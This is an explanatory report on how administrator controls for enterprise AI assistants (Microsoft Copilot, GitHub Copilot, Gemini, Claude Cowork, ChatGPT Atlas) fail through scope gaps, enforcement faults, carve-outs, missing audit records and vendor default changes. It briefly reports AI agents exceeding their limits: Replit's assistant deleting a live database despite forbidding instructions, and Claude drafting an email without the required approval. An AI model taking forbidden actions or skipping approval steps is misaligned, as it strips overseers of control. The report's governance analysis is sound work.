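# Gaps Between Administrator Settings and What AI Systems Do

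## What is an administrator control, and where can it fail?

An administrator control is a setting that an organisation uses to permit, block, limit or record what an AI product does for its users. Businesses, universities and public bodies that buy AI assistants from companies such as Microsoft, Google, GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic manage these settings on a web page called the control panel. For instance, they can decide whether staff may use the assistant in their email and which documents it may read.

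Each setting involves four parties. The vendor builds the product, runs it on its own servers and writes the help pages and contract terms that describe what the setting does. The administrator, usually someone in the customer's IT department, chooses the value. The user types requests to the assistant and may never see the control panel. The auditor, who may be internal or from an outside firm, arrives months later and asks for proof that the setting worked as assumed. Usually only the vendor can read the code that implements a setting, so the other three depend on the vendor's descriptions and what they can observe.

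Each customer has a tenant, its own separate account and data within the vendor's cloud service. File permissions, an older form of protection, already limit who can open what there. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office software, can reach only the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user could already open. Administrator controls apply in addition to these permissions. They matter when a person is allowed to open a file but the organisation does not want an AI system to process it, or when permissions have become looser over the years than anyone intended.

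### The main kinds of control

A feature switch turns a capability on or off. GitHub, for example, has one that determines whether staff can use Copilot, its coding assistant, from the command line. "Off" can mean different things, however. A vendor may only hide the assistant's button while the system behind it keeps processing data. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* warns buyers to rule this out.

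A content restriction leaves the feature on but blocks it from using some of the organisation's data, as GitHub's content exclusion does for chosen code files. Data-use opt-outs concern what the vendor may do with the data afterwards, especially whether it may train new models on it. Retention limits set how long the vendor stores prompts, answers and files. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* gives the default retention period as indefinite for organisations on the Enterprise plan of its Claude assistant, unless the organisation sets a rule or a user deletes the material sooner. Logging settings determine what record is kept of the assistant's actions, but they don't restrict what it can do.

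Vendors group administrator controls in different ways. GitHub, for example, has divided its settings into feature policies, privacy policies, and model policies, which govern the AI models that staff can use.

### A payroll file and its label

Suppose a haulage company with a few hundred staff gives everyone an AI assistant but forbids it to read payroll files. Nobody can write that rule until software can distinguish a payroll file from a delivery schedule. The controls in this example follow Microsoft's, which have detailed public documentation.

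Organisations usually mark sensitive files and emails with a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that other software can act on. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares it to a stamp. The label is plain text in the file's metadata, the data that describes the file, so it stays with the file wherever someone saves it. A label can also encrypt the file or add a watermark, but an organisation can apply one that only names the file's sensitivity. If a spreadsheet's "Payroll" label does only that, the assistant may still have full access to the spreadsheet.

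A data loss prevention (DLP) policy closes that gap. It is a rule that stops software from processing or sending content that meets set conditions. In Microsoft's version, the administrator selects Copilot as the place where the rule applies, adds the condition that an item carries a certain label, and chooses the action that prevents Copilot from processing it. Microsoft gives the example of a made-up firm that blocks Copilot from processing anything labelled "Personal" or "Highly Confidential", and the haulage company does the same with "Payroll". The rule depends on the label, so if a manager retypes ten salaries into an unlabelled email, it does not apply to that email.

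### From the setting to the evidence

The chain starts with the vendor's description. The haulage company's administrator reads on a help page that the policy excludes labelled files, and forms an idea of what "block" will mean. Saving the form creates a stored value, which is an entry in the vendor's systems for this tenant, label and action. Stored values can conflict. If a programmer has Copilot through two organisations in the same enterprise and the organisations' settings differ, GitHub usually applies the less restrictive one, so a feature that one administrator disabled can still be enabled for that programmer.

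The vendor's systems must then deliver the value to every surface where people use the product, such as the word processor, the website or the phone app. Microsoft says a changed DLP policy can take up to four hours to show in Copilot. Google says in *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* that a change to the data its Gemini assistant may search can take up to 48 hours. In the meantime, the panel can show the new value while the assistant still uses the old one.

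On each surface, the setting's value has to reach an enforcement point, the software that reads the setting and allows or refuses an action. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, splits this job between a policy decision point, which determines whether a request is permissible, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. To the customer, the two look like a single component.

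Enforcement points vary considerably in strength. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents, which are assistants that act through other software, and sorts them partly by how they enforce rules. Some have no enforcement and rely on the agent's best effort. Others have a second AI model review each action, run fixed code that involves no AI, or ask the user every time. An instruction in the assistant's prompt, such as "never open payroll files", is a weak control. As *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out, it makes a violation less likely but does not block one, whereas access control refuses the action unconditionally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite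 instructions that forbade it.

When a payroll clerk asks the assistant for last month's overtime bill, its search finds the labelled spreadsheet, but the enforcement point blocks access, so the assistant answers from other files or from none. It can surprise people that, under the rule Microsoft describes, a blocked file can still appear among the citations even though its contents stay out of the answer. A title like "Redundancies, March" reveals sensitive information by itself.

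The event should leave an entry in the audit log, a record of who or what took each action. Organisations keep this log for security and compliance checks. An entry for Copilot includes the user, the time, the application, the files that Copilot consulted, their labels and whether each action succeeded. If a policy blocked access, Microsoft adds details of the policy. A customer's own systems can also collect records of AI use through a compliance API, an interface that the vendor provides. *Access the Compliance API* lists activity events, chat data and file content among the data that Anthropic's API returns, and OpenAI offers a similar API for ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers.

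The auditor sees only a screenshot of the administrator panel, an export of the log, and perhaps a signed statement from the vendor. The screenshot proves what value was stored on one day, but not what happened to the spreadsheet. Robert Kirk, founder of the consultancy InterGen Data, told TechTarget that companies should also be able to see how their settings have changed over time, and should look for behavioural evidence, such as whether data is still leaving their systems for an AI model.

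### Five places where the chain breaks

A scope gap occurs when a setting works where it applies but does not cover a particular feature or surface. For example, the haulage company's rule holds in the word processor, but the vendor then adds the assistant to a phone app that does not check the rule. Microsoft documents real limits of this kind. Its label rule does not cover calendar invites, or emails from before 1 January 2025. For a long time, the only files it covered were those in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, so it did not cover a labelled payroll spreadsheet on the clerk's own laptop. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) reported that Microsoft expected to finish closing that gap by June 2026.

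A vendor can also change a setting's scope or default without any action by the customer. It may redefine what the setting governs, or add a feature that is default-on, which means active until someone turns it off. Such changes sometimes favour the customer. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), the extension to other storage needed no action from administrators, so a rule saved long before came to block more files. Other changes can weaken protection just as quietly. Kirk told TechTarget that a vendor can remove, rename or change a setting in a later release without breaking the agreement, while a contractual promise about customer data continues to bind.

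An enforcement failure is a fault in which the system doesn't apply a control that is set correctly. For example, the spreadsheet has the right label, the rule covers it and the value is correct, but the assistant summarises the file anyway. Microsoft 365 Copilot once did this with emails labelled confidential. Administrators can't discover this kind of fault by reading the help pages, so they need a test, a suspicious log entry or an admission from the vendor.

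With a carve-out, by contrast, the software works as the vendor documented. A carve-out is an exception, in the terms or help pages, under which the vendor keeps or uses data despite an opt-out. The haulage company might opt out of training under terms that still let the vendor train on any conversation a user rates. If the clerk then clicks the thumbs-up under an answer about wages, the vendor can train on that conversation. Content restrictions have exceptions too. If an administrator turns off Drive, Google's file storage, as a source for Gemini, the assistant will no longer search Drive unprompted. It will still consult a Drive file that the user asks about or has open, as Google explains on the help page that describes the switch.

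In the last case, the restriction may have worked, but there is no record to show that it did. According to Microsoft's notice, the 2025 preview that first extended its label rule to emails supported neither alerts nor audit records. A customer's own settings can also leave records missing. While an organisation has Anthropic's Compliance API switched off, Anthropic records almost none of the organisation's activity events, and no one can recover the missing ones later.

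The five need largely different remedies. Only the vendor can repair a fault. An administrator may be able to close a scope gap with a second setting, and a carve-out usually requires a lawyer.

### What makes a gap silent

A gap is silent when the control panel does not show it and it produces no error or warning. In every case above, the haulage company's panel could still show "Payroll: blocked". Silent gaps last longer because staff complain the same morning when a rule blocks too much, but not when the assistant finds a file that should have been blocked.

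Administrators can miss a control's limits even when those limits are documented. GitHub publishes a table showing how nine policies apply across eight surfaces, with a note that the policy named "Copilot can search the web" has no effect on the internet access of Copilot cloud agent, the version that can work through coding tasks without a programmer at the keyboard. An administrator who goes only by the policy's name could easily assume that it covers the agent's internet access too. Other gaps do appear in a log. If an administrator of a Claude Console organisation (an account for developers) turns the Compliance API off, Anthropic logs who did so and when, even though it stops logging most of what follows.

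### Why AI features strain older controls

An AI assistant reads across applications, so administrators can no longer safely assume that the email program's settings govern email. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) announced on 22 April a layer that lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive together. Google also has a separate switch for Gemini in each application, but cautions that when Gemini is off in Drive, a user in Gmail can still ask it about a Drive file. The switch controls only where the assistant appears, so a haulage company that keeps its payroll in Drive might well assume, wrongly, that turning Gemini off there stops it from reading the payroll files.

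Labels also don't cover everything Copilot reads. When someone labels a meeting invite, Microsoft applies the label to the body but not to the date, time or recipients. Copilot can therefore answer "What meetings do I have on Monday?" with unlabeled data. If the head of personnel is meeting three drivers, the recipient list may be the sensitive part of the invite.

The number of surfaces that a control has to cover also grows. Microsoft's guide to Copilot's audit log lists more than thirty host applications, and Outlook alone accounts for three: the program in general, the side pane, and the space where a user composes an email. Engineers have to connect each one to an enforcement point, and they may forget to do this when a new one is added.

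The third problem is that the same request can give different results on different tries. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, five times per task, with random sampling turned off wherever the vendor allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. The agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they took, and the researchers note that varying sequences complicate compliance auditing.

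Those tasks included web research and airline customer service, so the scores do not measure how often an assistant would get past a payroll rule. How far the inconsistency carries over depends on the enforcement point. If fixed code guards the spreadsheet, the variation affects only whether the assistant tries to open it, but if another AI model guards it, the refusal can also vary. Michael and Roesner found a similar problem when they tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Although they had set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, apparently because an AI reviewer had approved the step on the user's behalf. This was an individual user's setting rather than an administrator's, but it gave the user less control than its label implied.

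One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a control works, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated tests. If an assistant leaks payroll data on one request in twenty, and each try is independent, five tests in a row will show no leak about 77% of the time.

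## Why do new AI features start outside existing restrictions?

When a vendor adds a feature that reads files or stores conversations in a new way, existing controls do not cover it until engineers connect them. GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released features before finishing that work. For example, release notes and help pages show GitHub slowly extending Copilot's content exclusion from one surface to the next over almost two years.

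### How content exclusion works

Administrators use content exclusion to tell Copilot which files to ignore. An obvious candidate is `.env`, a file where programmers often keep the passwords and access keys their software needs. Suppose the haulage company employs two programmers, and its `.env` file holds the password to the payroll database. The programmers need to open the file, but the company does not want its contents to reach an AI model.

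The administrator types file paths or patterns into a box on the Copilot settings page. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* gives the examples `secrets.json`, which excludes every file of that name in a repository (a project's folder of code and its history), and `/scripts/**`, which excludes everything in the `scripts` folder. A rule can also cover every `.env` file on a programmer's computer, inside a repository or not. A rule set for an enterprise applies to all its Copilot users, but one set for an organisation applies only to people who got their Copilot licence from that organisation, so it may not cover a colleague with a licence from a sister organisation.

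According to GitHub, Copilot stops offering inline suggestions (completions that appear as someone types) in an excluded file and doesn't use the file for suggestions elsewhere. It also leaves the file out of chat answers and reviews of proposed code changes.

The Copilot extension, an add-on to the programmer's editor, does much of the checking itself. It sends the address of the current repository to GitHub's server, which returns the rules that apply. The extension can then compare each file's path with the patterns in those rules. This is also why a changed rule can take up to 30 minutes to take effect in an editor that is already open, and why reloading the editor applies the change sooner.

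### Why agents could still read excluded files

With inline suggestions and ordinary chat, the extension and the programmer largely choose what the AI model receives. The extension sends text from the open file, and perhaps from some related files, along with the request. A check in the extension can keep an excluded file's text from being sent.

Agent mode reverses the order. The programmer describes a task, such as making the overtime report run faster, and the model selects the files it needs. It uses the surrounding software to search the project, open a file or run a command, then picks the next step based on the result. The password in the `.env` file could reach the model through a file-reading tool, search results, or the output of a terminal command that prints the file. Excluding the file therefore requires a check on each route or a single check beneath them all. GitHub stated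 in its help pages that agent mode did not support exclusion. It gave no reason, but the need to cover every route is probably why.

Copilot CLI is a separate program that runs in a terminal. A programmer can use it with no editor open, so the editor's extension can't check anything. GitHub's *Application card* describes a different safeguard: the CLI works within the current directory and asks permission before it modifies a file or runs a command. However, the programmer grants that permission, and the administrator's rule doesn't affect it. The directory limit usually doesn't exclude the `.env` file either, because that file is usually in the directory where the programmer is working.

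The cloud agent runs even further from the editor, on GitHub's side, in a temporary computing environment that GitHub creates for each session and destroys afterwards. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* warned in April 2026 that the agent "can see and update excluded files". Many teams keep `.env` files out of the shared repository, so the agent would never receive a copy. But proprietary source code has to be in the repository, and an organisation that had excluded it from Copilot would have found that the agent could still read and rewrite it.

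### From the editor to the command line

On 12 November 2024, GitHub made content exclusion generally available, meaning finished and open to all eligible customers (GitHub, 2024). On 23 January 2025, it extended content exclusion to Copilot on the GitHub website as a preview (GitHub, 2025). GitHub previewed agent mode the following month and released its coding agent (now the cloud agent) and the CLI later that year.

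GitHub was slow to extend content exclusions to Copilot's agent features. In April 2026, more than a year after agent mode appeared, GitHub's instructions for setting exclusions opened with a note that the CLI, the coding agent and agent mode in editors did not support them. *GitHub改善Copilot程式碼審查，組織可統一控管Runner與內容排除設定*, a report from the Taiwanese technology news site iThome, covered the 12 June change that made Copilot code review follow exclusions. By then, GitHub had rebuilt code review as an agent too.

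In late August the note on the instructions page still named the CLI and agent mode. On 2 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* that the app and the CLI now respected exclusions set at any level. The app is a desktop program for directing several agent sessions at once. GitHub built it on the CLI, so a check in the CLI could serve both, which may be why they gained the control together.

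The September release named no other surface. The table below is a small coverage matrix, which shows the surfaces where each setting applies. This one covers only content exclusion and adds the date of the evidence.

| Surface | Does content exclusion apply? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions and ordinary chat in editors | Yes | General release, November 2024 |
| Chat on the GitHub website | Yes, in preview | Preview began January 2025; still a preview in August 2026 |
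| Code review | Yes | Change of June 2026 |
| CLI and desktop app | Yes | Release of September 2026 |
| Edit and agent modes in editors | No | Help page of August 2026; absent from the September release |
| Cloud agent | No in April 2026; unclear since | Warning gone from the instructions by August 2026 |

The cloud agent's status is the hardest to determine. GitHub removed it from the list of unsupported products between April and late August. It may have added support or moved the information to another page. The removal doesn't confirm that the agent follows the rule, so an organisation with sensitive code in its repositories has reason to test the agent before relying on the rule.

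Going by GitHub's announcements, a programmer at the haulage company can now have two Copilot windows open on the same project, one running the CLI, which ignores the `.env` file, and the other running the editor's agent mode, which can read it. Content exclusion worked in the editor before it worked anywhere else, but it now works there only in part.

GitHub's own procedure for testing file exclusions would not reveal this gap. The administrator opens an ordinary file and makes an edit that should produce a suggestion, then makes the same edit in an excluded file and checks that no suggestion appears. For chat, the administrator attaches the excluded file and types "explain this file". If the rule works, Copilot cannot use the file for its answer and does not list it as a reference. These are reasonable tests of suggestions and ordinary chat, but no step switches the chat panel to agent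 mode, so an exclusion can pass every test and still not apply to the agent.

### What an exclusion misses on surfaces it covers

Exclusions have some gaps even in the Copilot features they cover. GitHub says they do not apply to symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files stored elsewhere, or to repositories on remote filesystems. Copilot may also get information about an excluded file from the editor, such as the type of data a function in that file handles. This is unlikely to reveal a password, but it could matter to a firm that excludes code to protect a trade secret.

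*把 .env 排除就安全了？* ("Exclude .env and it's safe?"), a Taiwanese forum article by the pseudonymous programmer ryanvale (2026), describes a leak that no rule about files can prevent. In its hypothetical example, the agent obeys the exclusion and never opens `.env`, but it runs the project's tests, as programmers want it to. One test fails and prints the full header of a web request, including the access token, and the agent reads the token in the output. Error messages and diagnostic commands do print such things, and ryanvale suggests masking secrets in the output before the agent receives it. An exclusion covers a file, but the organisation usually wants to protect the data in it, which can also appear elsewhere.

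On 7 October, GitHub (2026) made a stronger barrier, local sandboxing, generally available. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which a program can reach only what a policy allows. GitHub's version uses operating system controls on Windows, macOS and Linux to restrict which files, networks and login credentials are available to the commands that Copilot starts. An enterprise can require the sandbox and set limits that programmers cannot loosen. Because the operating system enforces these limits beneath the agent, it matters less which command the agent uses to read a file.

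If the haulage company's tests need the database password, they will fail if the sandbox blocks them from reading the `.env` file. If the sandbox lets them read it, they may still print the password. Sandboxing also works only on certain surfaces. GitHub named the CLI, the app, and those sessions in Visual Studio Code (VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor) that run through a component called Agent Host. An administrator who adopts sandboxing to cover the gap in content exclusion therefore has to check which kind of session the programmers use.

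Similar problems affect ignore files, which are text files in a project that list paths for a tool to skip. They are modeled on `.gitignore`, which keeps files out of a project's shared history. Copilot's extension for VS Code looks for one named `.copilotignore`. In 2025 the documentation for Cursor, an AI code editor, warned that its `.cursorignore` file could not stop the agent's terminal commands from reaching the listed files. As with agent mode, this happens because terminal commands bypass Cursor's own file reader, which checks the list. Ignore files are also easier to undo than an administrator's rule, since anyone who can edit the project can edit the list.

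### Seventy-two combinations

Content exclusion is one of nine Copilot policies in a table that GitHub publishes. Others cover web search, the choice of AI models, and Copilot Memory. The table shows each policy's coverage on each of eight surfaces: code editors, the cloud agent, agents from other companies, the CLI, the desktop app, chat on the GitHub website, code review, and Spark, a tool that builds small applications from a description.

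The table has 72 combinations of surface and policy. Each new surface adds nine, and each new policy adds one for every surface. The version GitHub published in June 2026 had seven surfaces and 63 cells, and by August the desktop app had become the eighth surface. GitHub did not list the table among its Copilot reference pages in mid-April 2026, so administrators probably had no such overview during agent mode's first year.

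GitHub cautions that the table records whether a policy applies to a surface, which doesn't necessarily show whether the surface has the capability. A blank may therefore mean that the surface lacks the capability, which is harmless, or that it has the capability but the policy does not govern it. For example, the web-search policy does not limit the cloud agent's internet access.

A separate control limits the agent's internet access. According to GitHub, the cloud agent has a firewall that is on by default and blocks connections to unauthorised addresses. An administrator who concludes from the blank cell that the agent can connect to any address is therefore mistaken. To find out what the agent can reach, the administrator has to know that the firewall exists and check its settings.

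The policy on models has a similar exception. An organisation can choose which AI models its staff may use through Copilot, perhaps because its lawyers have approved only some model providers. But Copilot code review may use models that the organisation has not enabled. GitHub says it tunes a particular mix of models and prompts for reviewing code, and that replacing one would probably make the reviews worse. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but the settings page's name, "Models", doesn't indicate the exception.

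Some cells can't be reduced to a yes or no. One policy lets firms block suggestions that match publicly available code, which some do for fear of infringing copyright. According to a footnote, the policy works only in "annotate mode" on two surfaces, which suggests that Copilot marks the matching code there instead of blocking it, even if the firm chose to block it.

The table also has only one column for all code editors, while GitHub's separate table for content exclusion lists seven editors and distinguishes inline suggestions from chat in each. Even that more detailed table has no column for agent mode, which GitHub lists as unsupported in a note underneath. The first table's single "Content exclusion" cell for editors therefore represents several products and at least four ways of using them, at least one of which content exclusion doesn't cover.

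Whether a restriction applies can also depend on the software version. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an AI assistant to outside tools and data, and a company may want to allow only the connections it has approved. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* lists the earliest version of most programs that supports one such control, such as 1.109.3 for VS Code and 1.0.11 for the CLI. If one of the haulage company's programmers hasn't updated the editor, the company's approved list may not apply to that programmer, even though it applies to a colleague who has updated.

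GitHub planned to release that control in stages. In September 2025, it became available to users of VS Code's test edition (GitHub, *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders*, 2025). GitHub scheduled enforcement in the standard edition and in Visual Studio, another Microsoft editor, for October, and scheduled the coding agent and three other editors for October and November. There is a good case for this order, since administrators could check their lists on a few machines before a mistake locked everyone out of their tools. Until enforcement reached the other products, however, even a complete and correct list constrained almost nobody.

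The settings are also spread across several control panels. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes three systems for governing Copilot in VS Code: enterprise-managed settings for Copilot itself, device policies for the editor, and GitHub settings. They control different layers, and an organisation can use all three. Where controls overlap, Microsoft advises setting them in only one system if possible. A real company's coverage matrix thus draws on several panels, and no vendor's table shows which of them the company has configured.

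Merging features leaves fewer for each restriction to cover, but it can also take a choice away from administrators. GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would merge the cloud agent with Copilot chat on the website and in the mobile app, no earlier than 28 September, and put them all under a single policy. Content exclusion applied to website chat but had not applied to the cloud agent. A company that allowed the chat and blocked the agent would have to allow or block both.

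### Claude Cowork and the missing records

Scope gaps also affect controls that record what people do. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can carry out multi-step tasks such as turning a folder of receipts into an expenses report. At first, Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports did not include Cowork activity. An organisation that had set up all three could see what an employee asked in Claude's ordinary chat, but had no central record if the same employee gave Cowork the company's accounts to reorganise.

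By August 2026 Anthropic had closed part of this gap. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta for Enterprise plan customers that covers Cowork on the desktop, the web and phones. It also covers Claude Code, its programming agent, on the command line and in the desktop app. For each session, the API returns one transcript of the prompts, responses and tool use, with timestamps and the user's verified identity.

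The new records come from transcripts that Anthropic keeps on its servers, so the original gap probably existed because an API can return only what the vendor has collected. Ordinary chats pass through the vendor's website, where the vendor stores them anyway, but an agent that works on someone's own computer need not leave a full transcript anywhere else.

The beta omits Claude Code on the web and Claude Code used through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. It also omits sessions that run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which some large companies prefer because they already have contracts there. Anthropic's list of the tool activity it captures includes web tools and MCP connections, but doesn't mention files that an agent opens on the user's own disk, which someone investigating a payroll leak would want to know about first. The announcement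 concerns only the Compliance API, so it is no evidence that the audit logs or data exports changed.

A customer can also keep the old gap without noticing. Anthropic delivers the session records through new endpoints, the addresses that a customer's software calls to fetch data, and assures customers that the data they already collect will not change. Existing collection programs therefore keep working, but one written for Claude chats will collect only Claude chats until someone adds the new endpoints. If the haulage company's IT manager reads that the API "now covers Cowork" and leaves the program alone, it will still miss the Cowork records, now because of the company's setup rather than a limit in Anthropic's API.

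Some organisations had another source of records, because Anthropic's agents can export activity data through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending out records of what software does. Anthropic says customers who use it can keep doing so, but they have to run the system that receives the data. Anthropic gives avoiding that kind of separate logging system as one reason for having a Compliance API.

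### What ChatGPT Atlas left out

OpenAI took a blunter approach with Atlas, the web browser with ChatGPT built in that it launched in October 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* warns that controls from elsewhere in a customer's workspace "do not automatically apply to Atlas unless listed on this page". Most administrators would assume that their existing controls cover the browser by default.

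Atlas was still excluded from many company controls in July 2026, when it was generally available to consumers and in beta for companies. It sent no records to OpenAI's Compliance API and did not connect to the systems that companies use for security monitoring or for finding documents in a lawsuit. Browsing data, the browser's memories of a user's actions, and the agent's activity might all fall outside a company's data retention and deletion rules. OpenAI did not tie Atlas data to a region, so customers had no assurance that it would be stored where they required. A company could not restrict Atlas to its own network addresses or keep it on a version that its IT staff had tested. OpenAI's security certifications did not cover Atlas.

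A few protections did carry over to Atlas. OpenAI does not train its models on Business or Enterprise customers' content in the browser. The switch for agent mode, in which ChatGPT acts on web pages by itself, applies to both ChatGPT and Atlas. This closes one scope gap, but administrators cannot allow the agent in ChatGPT while blocking it in the browser. Companies can also use device management software to set some of the browser's options, such as which extensions staff may install.

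The page is not easy to use as a checklist. In its list of missing features, OpenAI includes enforcement of single sign-on (staff logging in through the company's own system) that is "specific" to Atlas. Further down, OpenAI answers "yes" to whether a company can enforce single sign-on, because the workspace's existing settings also apply to Atlas. The two statements can both be true, but an administrator who stopped reading at the list would probably conclude that a company can't enforce single sign-on in Atlas.

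OpenAI advises companies to keep regulated, confidential and production data out of Atlas, and to treat the product as out of scope if they need any of the missing controls. This advice is clear but hard to follow, because people use browsers to open payroll systems, bank accounts and customer records. If the haulage company allows Atlas, the payroll website stays out of it only if the payroll clerk remembers a staff notice.

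The default setting makes the advice even harder to follow on the smaller Business plan. Atlas is on for Business customers without an administrator's approval, while for Enterprise customers it is off until a workspace owner enables it. The same warnings apply to both plans, but smaller firms are less likely to have someone whose job includes reading them.

### Would an administrator see the limit?

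The vendors have a reasonable defence. They label early releases as previews or betas, they publish the limits, and nobody has to put sensitive data into an unfinished product. GitHub placed its warning about content exclusion before the first step of the instructions. GitHub also explains that the CLI and the desktop app have separate policies, so a cautious company could have kept both switched off until September 2026 and then allowed them. If vendors had to connect every control before releasing anything, customers who don't need those controls would have to wait, and the vendors would learn later which controls matter.

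How well this defence works depends on whether the person relying on the setting learns of its limit. An administrator who set up content exclusion in November 2024 would have found nothing about agent mode on the help page, because agent mode did not exist yet. That administrator might have followed the instructions, tested the setting and moved on to other work. Three months later, agent mode arrived in an editor the company had already approved, in the same chat panel that had passed the test. To learn that the exclusion did not apply to agent mode, the administrator would have had to reread the help page for a task they had already finished.

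GitHub's instructions for the settings page describe a box for the paths to exclude and grey boxes that show rules from higher levels, but mention nothing there that shows which surfaces apply the exclusions. The page therefore would not obviously have alerted anyone to the gap, although GitHub had documented it publicly.

The preview label did not help much here either. Agent mode soon left preview, but the gap remained. On the GitHub website, content exclusion itself was still in preview in August 2026, nineteen months after it arrived there. An administrator who is wary of preview features may not think to check whether a restriction is also in preview.

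GitHub could name the unsupported surfaces in a line under the exclusion box, since it already describes other limits in the panel. A few of its policies apply to everyone who works in an enterprise's repositories, including people without a licence from that enterprise, and GitHub highlights this in each policy's description. When it planned to merge its chat and agent products, it added a "coming soon" entry to the settings page so that administrators could choose a value in advance. Adding the line would take similar work, though GitHub would have to update it with every release.

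The defence is strongest for Atlas on the Enterprise plan, where the product is separate and off. A workspace owner has to decide to turn it on before anyone can sign in, and so has a reason to read the list. The defence is weaker on the Business plan, where no one has to make that decision. For Cowork, an administrator would have had to notice that records were missing. A security team watching its feed of Claude chats would have seen records arriving normally every day, and the feed would have contained no Cowork sessions whether nobody used Cowork or the whole accounts department did.

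## What happens when a vendor changes a setting's scope or turns a feature on?

A vendor can weaken a restriction even if nobody in the organisation changes the setting. In December 2025, for example, Microsoft exempted two of Copilot's agents from the general switch for agents.

### Two agents outside the switch

The two agents were Researcher, which writes long reports from web pages and a company's own files, and Analyst, which analyzes spreadsheets and other data. On the Agents Settings page, an administrator can limit Copilot's agents to chosen people or groups, or select "No users". Anyone at the haulage company who selected "No users" would have expected the setting to cover Researcher and Analyst.

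On 12 November 2025, Microsoft posted *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (MC1185442) in the Message Center, where it tells administrators about coming changes. Microsoft warned that from 15 December, Researcher and Analyst would stay available to everyone with a Copilot licence, even where an administrator had disabled agents. The haulage company's setting would still show "No users", but a payroll clerk with a licence could give Analyst a spreadsheet of wages.

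Administrators could still block Researcher and Analyst in the Agent inventory, which lists individual agents, and Microsoft said that any block there would keep working as before. To preserve the old restriction, an administrator had to read the notice, realise that "No users" would soon have exceptions, and make sure that the inventory blocked both agents. Microsoft gave administrators until 15 December to act, 33 days after it published the notice.

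Microsoft revised the text on 4 December. In the first version, people could still have reached the two agents, Researcher and Analyst, through the chat's tools or by typing @ and the agent's name. In the revised version, where an administrator had disabled agents, the two would no longer appear in the chat's left-hand menu or respond to an @mention, but people could still reach them through the tools. An administrator who checked the menu and typed "@Researcher" would have found nothing and might well have concluded that the block worked.

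The revision also spread the rollout over "the next few weeks" after 15 December, so a test on 16 December could have found both agents blocked in a tenant where they became available again by New Year. The notice expired on 14 February 2026. An administrator who took over in March would have seen "No users" in the panel and no active notice explaining the exceptions to that setting.

### Gmail's default and who can override it

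On 10 November 2026, Google began rolling out two Gemini features in Gmail to everyone aged 18 or over who uses Workspace, its office suite. AI Overview puts a summary at the top of a long email thread, and "Help me write" drafts messages. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) quotes Google's announcement that the features "will be ON by default and can be disabled by the user". Google posted the announcement on the day the rollout began. The rollout could take up to 15 days, so colleagues at one company could get the features two weeks apart.

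According to Google's help pages, which Alamo also quotes, administrators can choose whether "smart features" start on or off for their staff, but "users can override the default in their individual settings". If the haulage company sets the default to off, the payroll clerk can still turn the summaries on. If the administrator doesn't select the right options on the page, Google sets no default and each user decides. A change can take up to 24 hours.

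Google does have a firmer control, which turns Gemini off only in Gmail and can be limited to certain departments. Google lists it only for the Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus plans and a few education plans. On other plans, administrators can recommend a value but apparently can't enforce it.

The summaries have no switch of their own. A user who doesn't want them has to turn off smart features, which also removes Gmail's sorting of mail into Primary, Social and Promotions tabs, its suggested replies, and AI writing help across other Workspace apps. An employee who misses the tabs has a good reason to override the company's default, and doing so also turns the summaries back on.

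Because of the same bundling, an old choice can have new effects. Someone who left smart features on so that Gmail would sort their mail now gets AI summaries of it too. Smart features are on by default except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan, so most companies elsewhere probably have them on without having chosen to.

### Settings that nobody has chosen

Google made a similar change in schools a few months earlier. Its Classroom software, which teachers use to set and collect work, has a control called "Gemini in Classroom". Until August 2026, the control gave access only to students aged 18 or over, so leaving it on in a secondary school had little effect. On 4 August, Google (2026) announced that from 10 August the control would cover students of all ages whose administrators had already granted access to Gemini. A control already set to "On" stayed on but now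 applied to children as well.

If an administrator had already turned Gemini in Classroom off for students, Google left it off for all of them. Microsoft's change to agents, by contrast, reversed part of an explicit refusal. A school that wanted Gemini only for students aged 18 and over had to put the under-18s in an organisational unit (a group of accounts that share settings) and turn it off there.

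GitHub has two Copilot policies for customers to choose whether generally available features and AI models start enabled or disabled when nobody has configured them. GitHub's guide to Copilot policies lists the policy for models as active and the policy for features as coming soon. A bank that has to vet every model could set the model default to disabled and approve models one at a time.

Leaving a policy undecided can also have an effect. For most Copilot policies, an enterprise can choose "Let organizations decide", which passes the choice to its organisations. But some employees get their licence directly from the enterprise rather than through an organisation. For them, another setting determines whether an undecided policy counts as enabled or disabled. An administrator who has never seen that setting might think the enterprise had taken no position, when the policy was already enabled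 or disabled for those employees.

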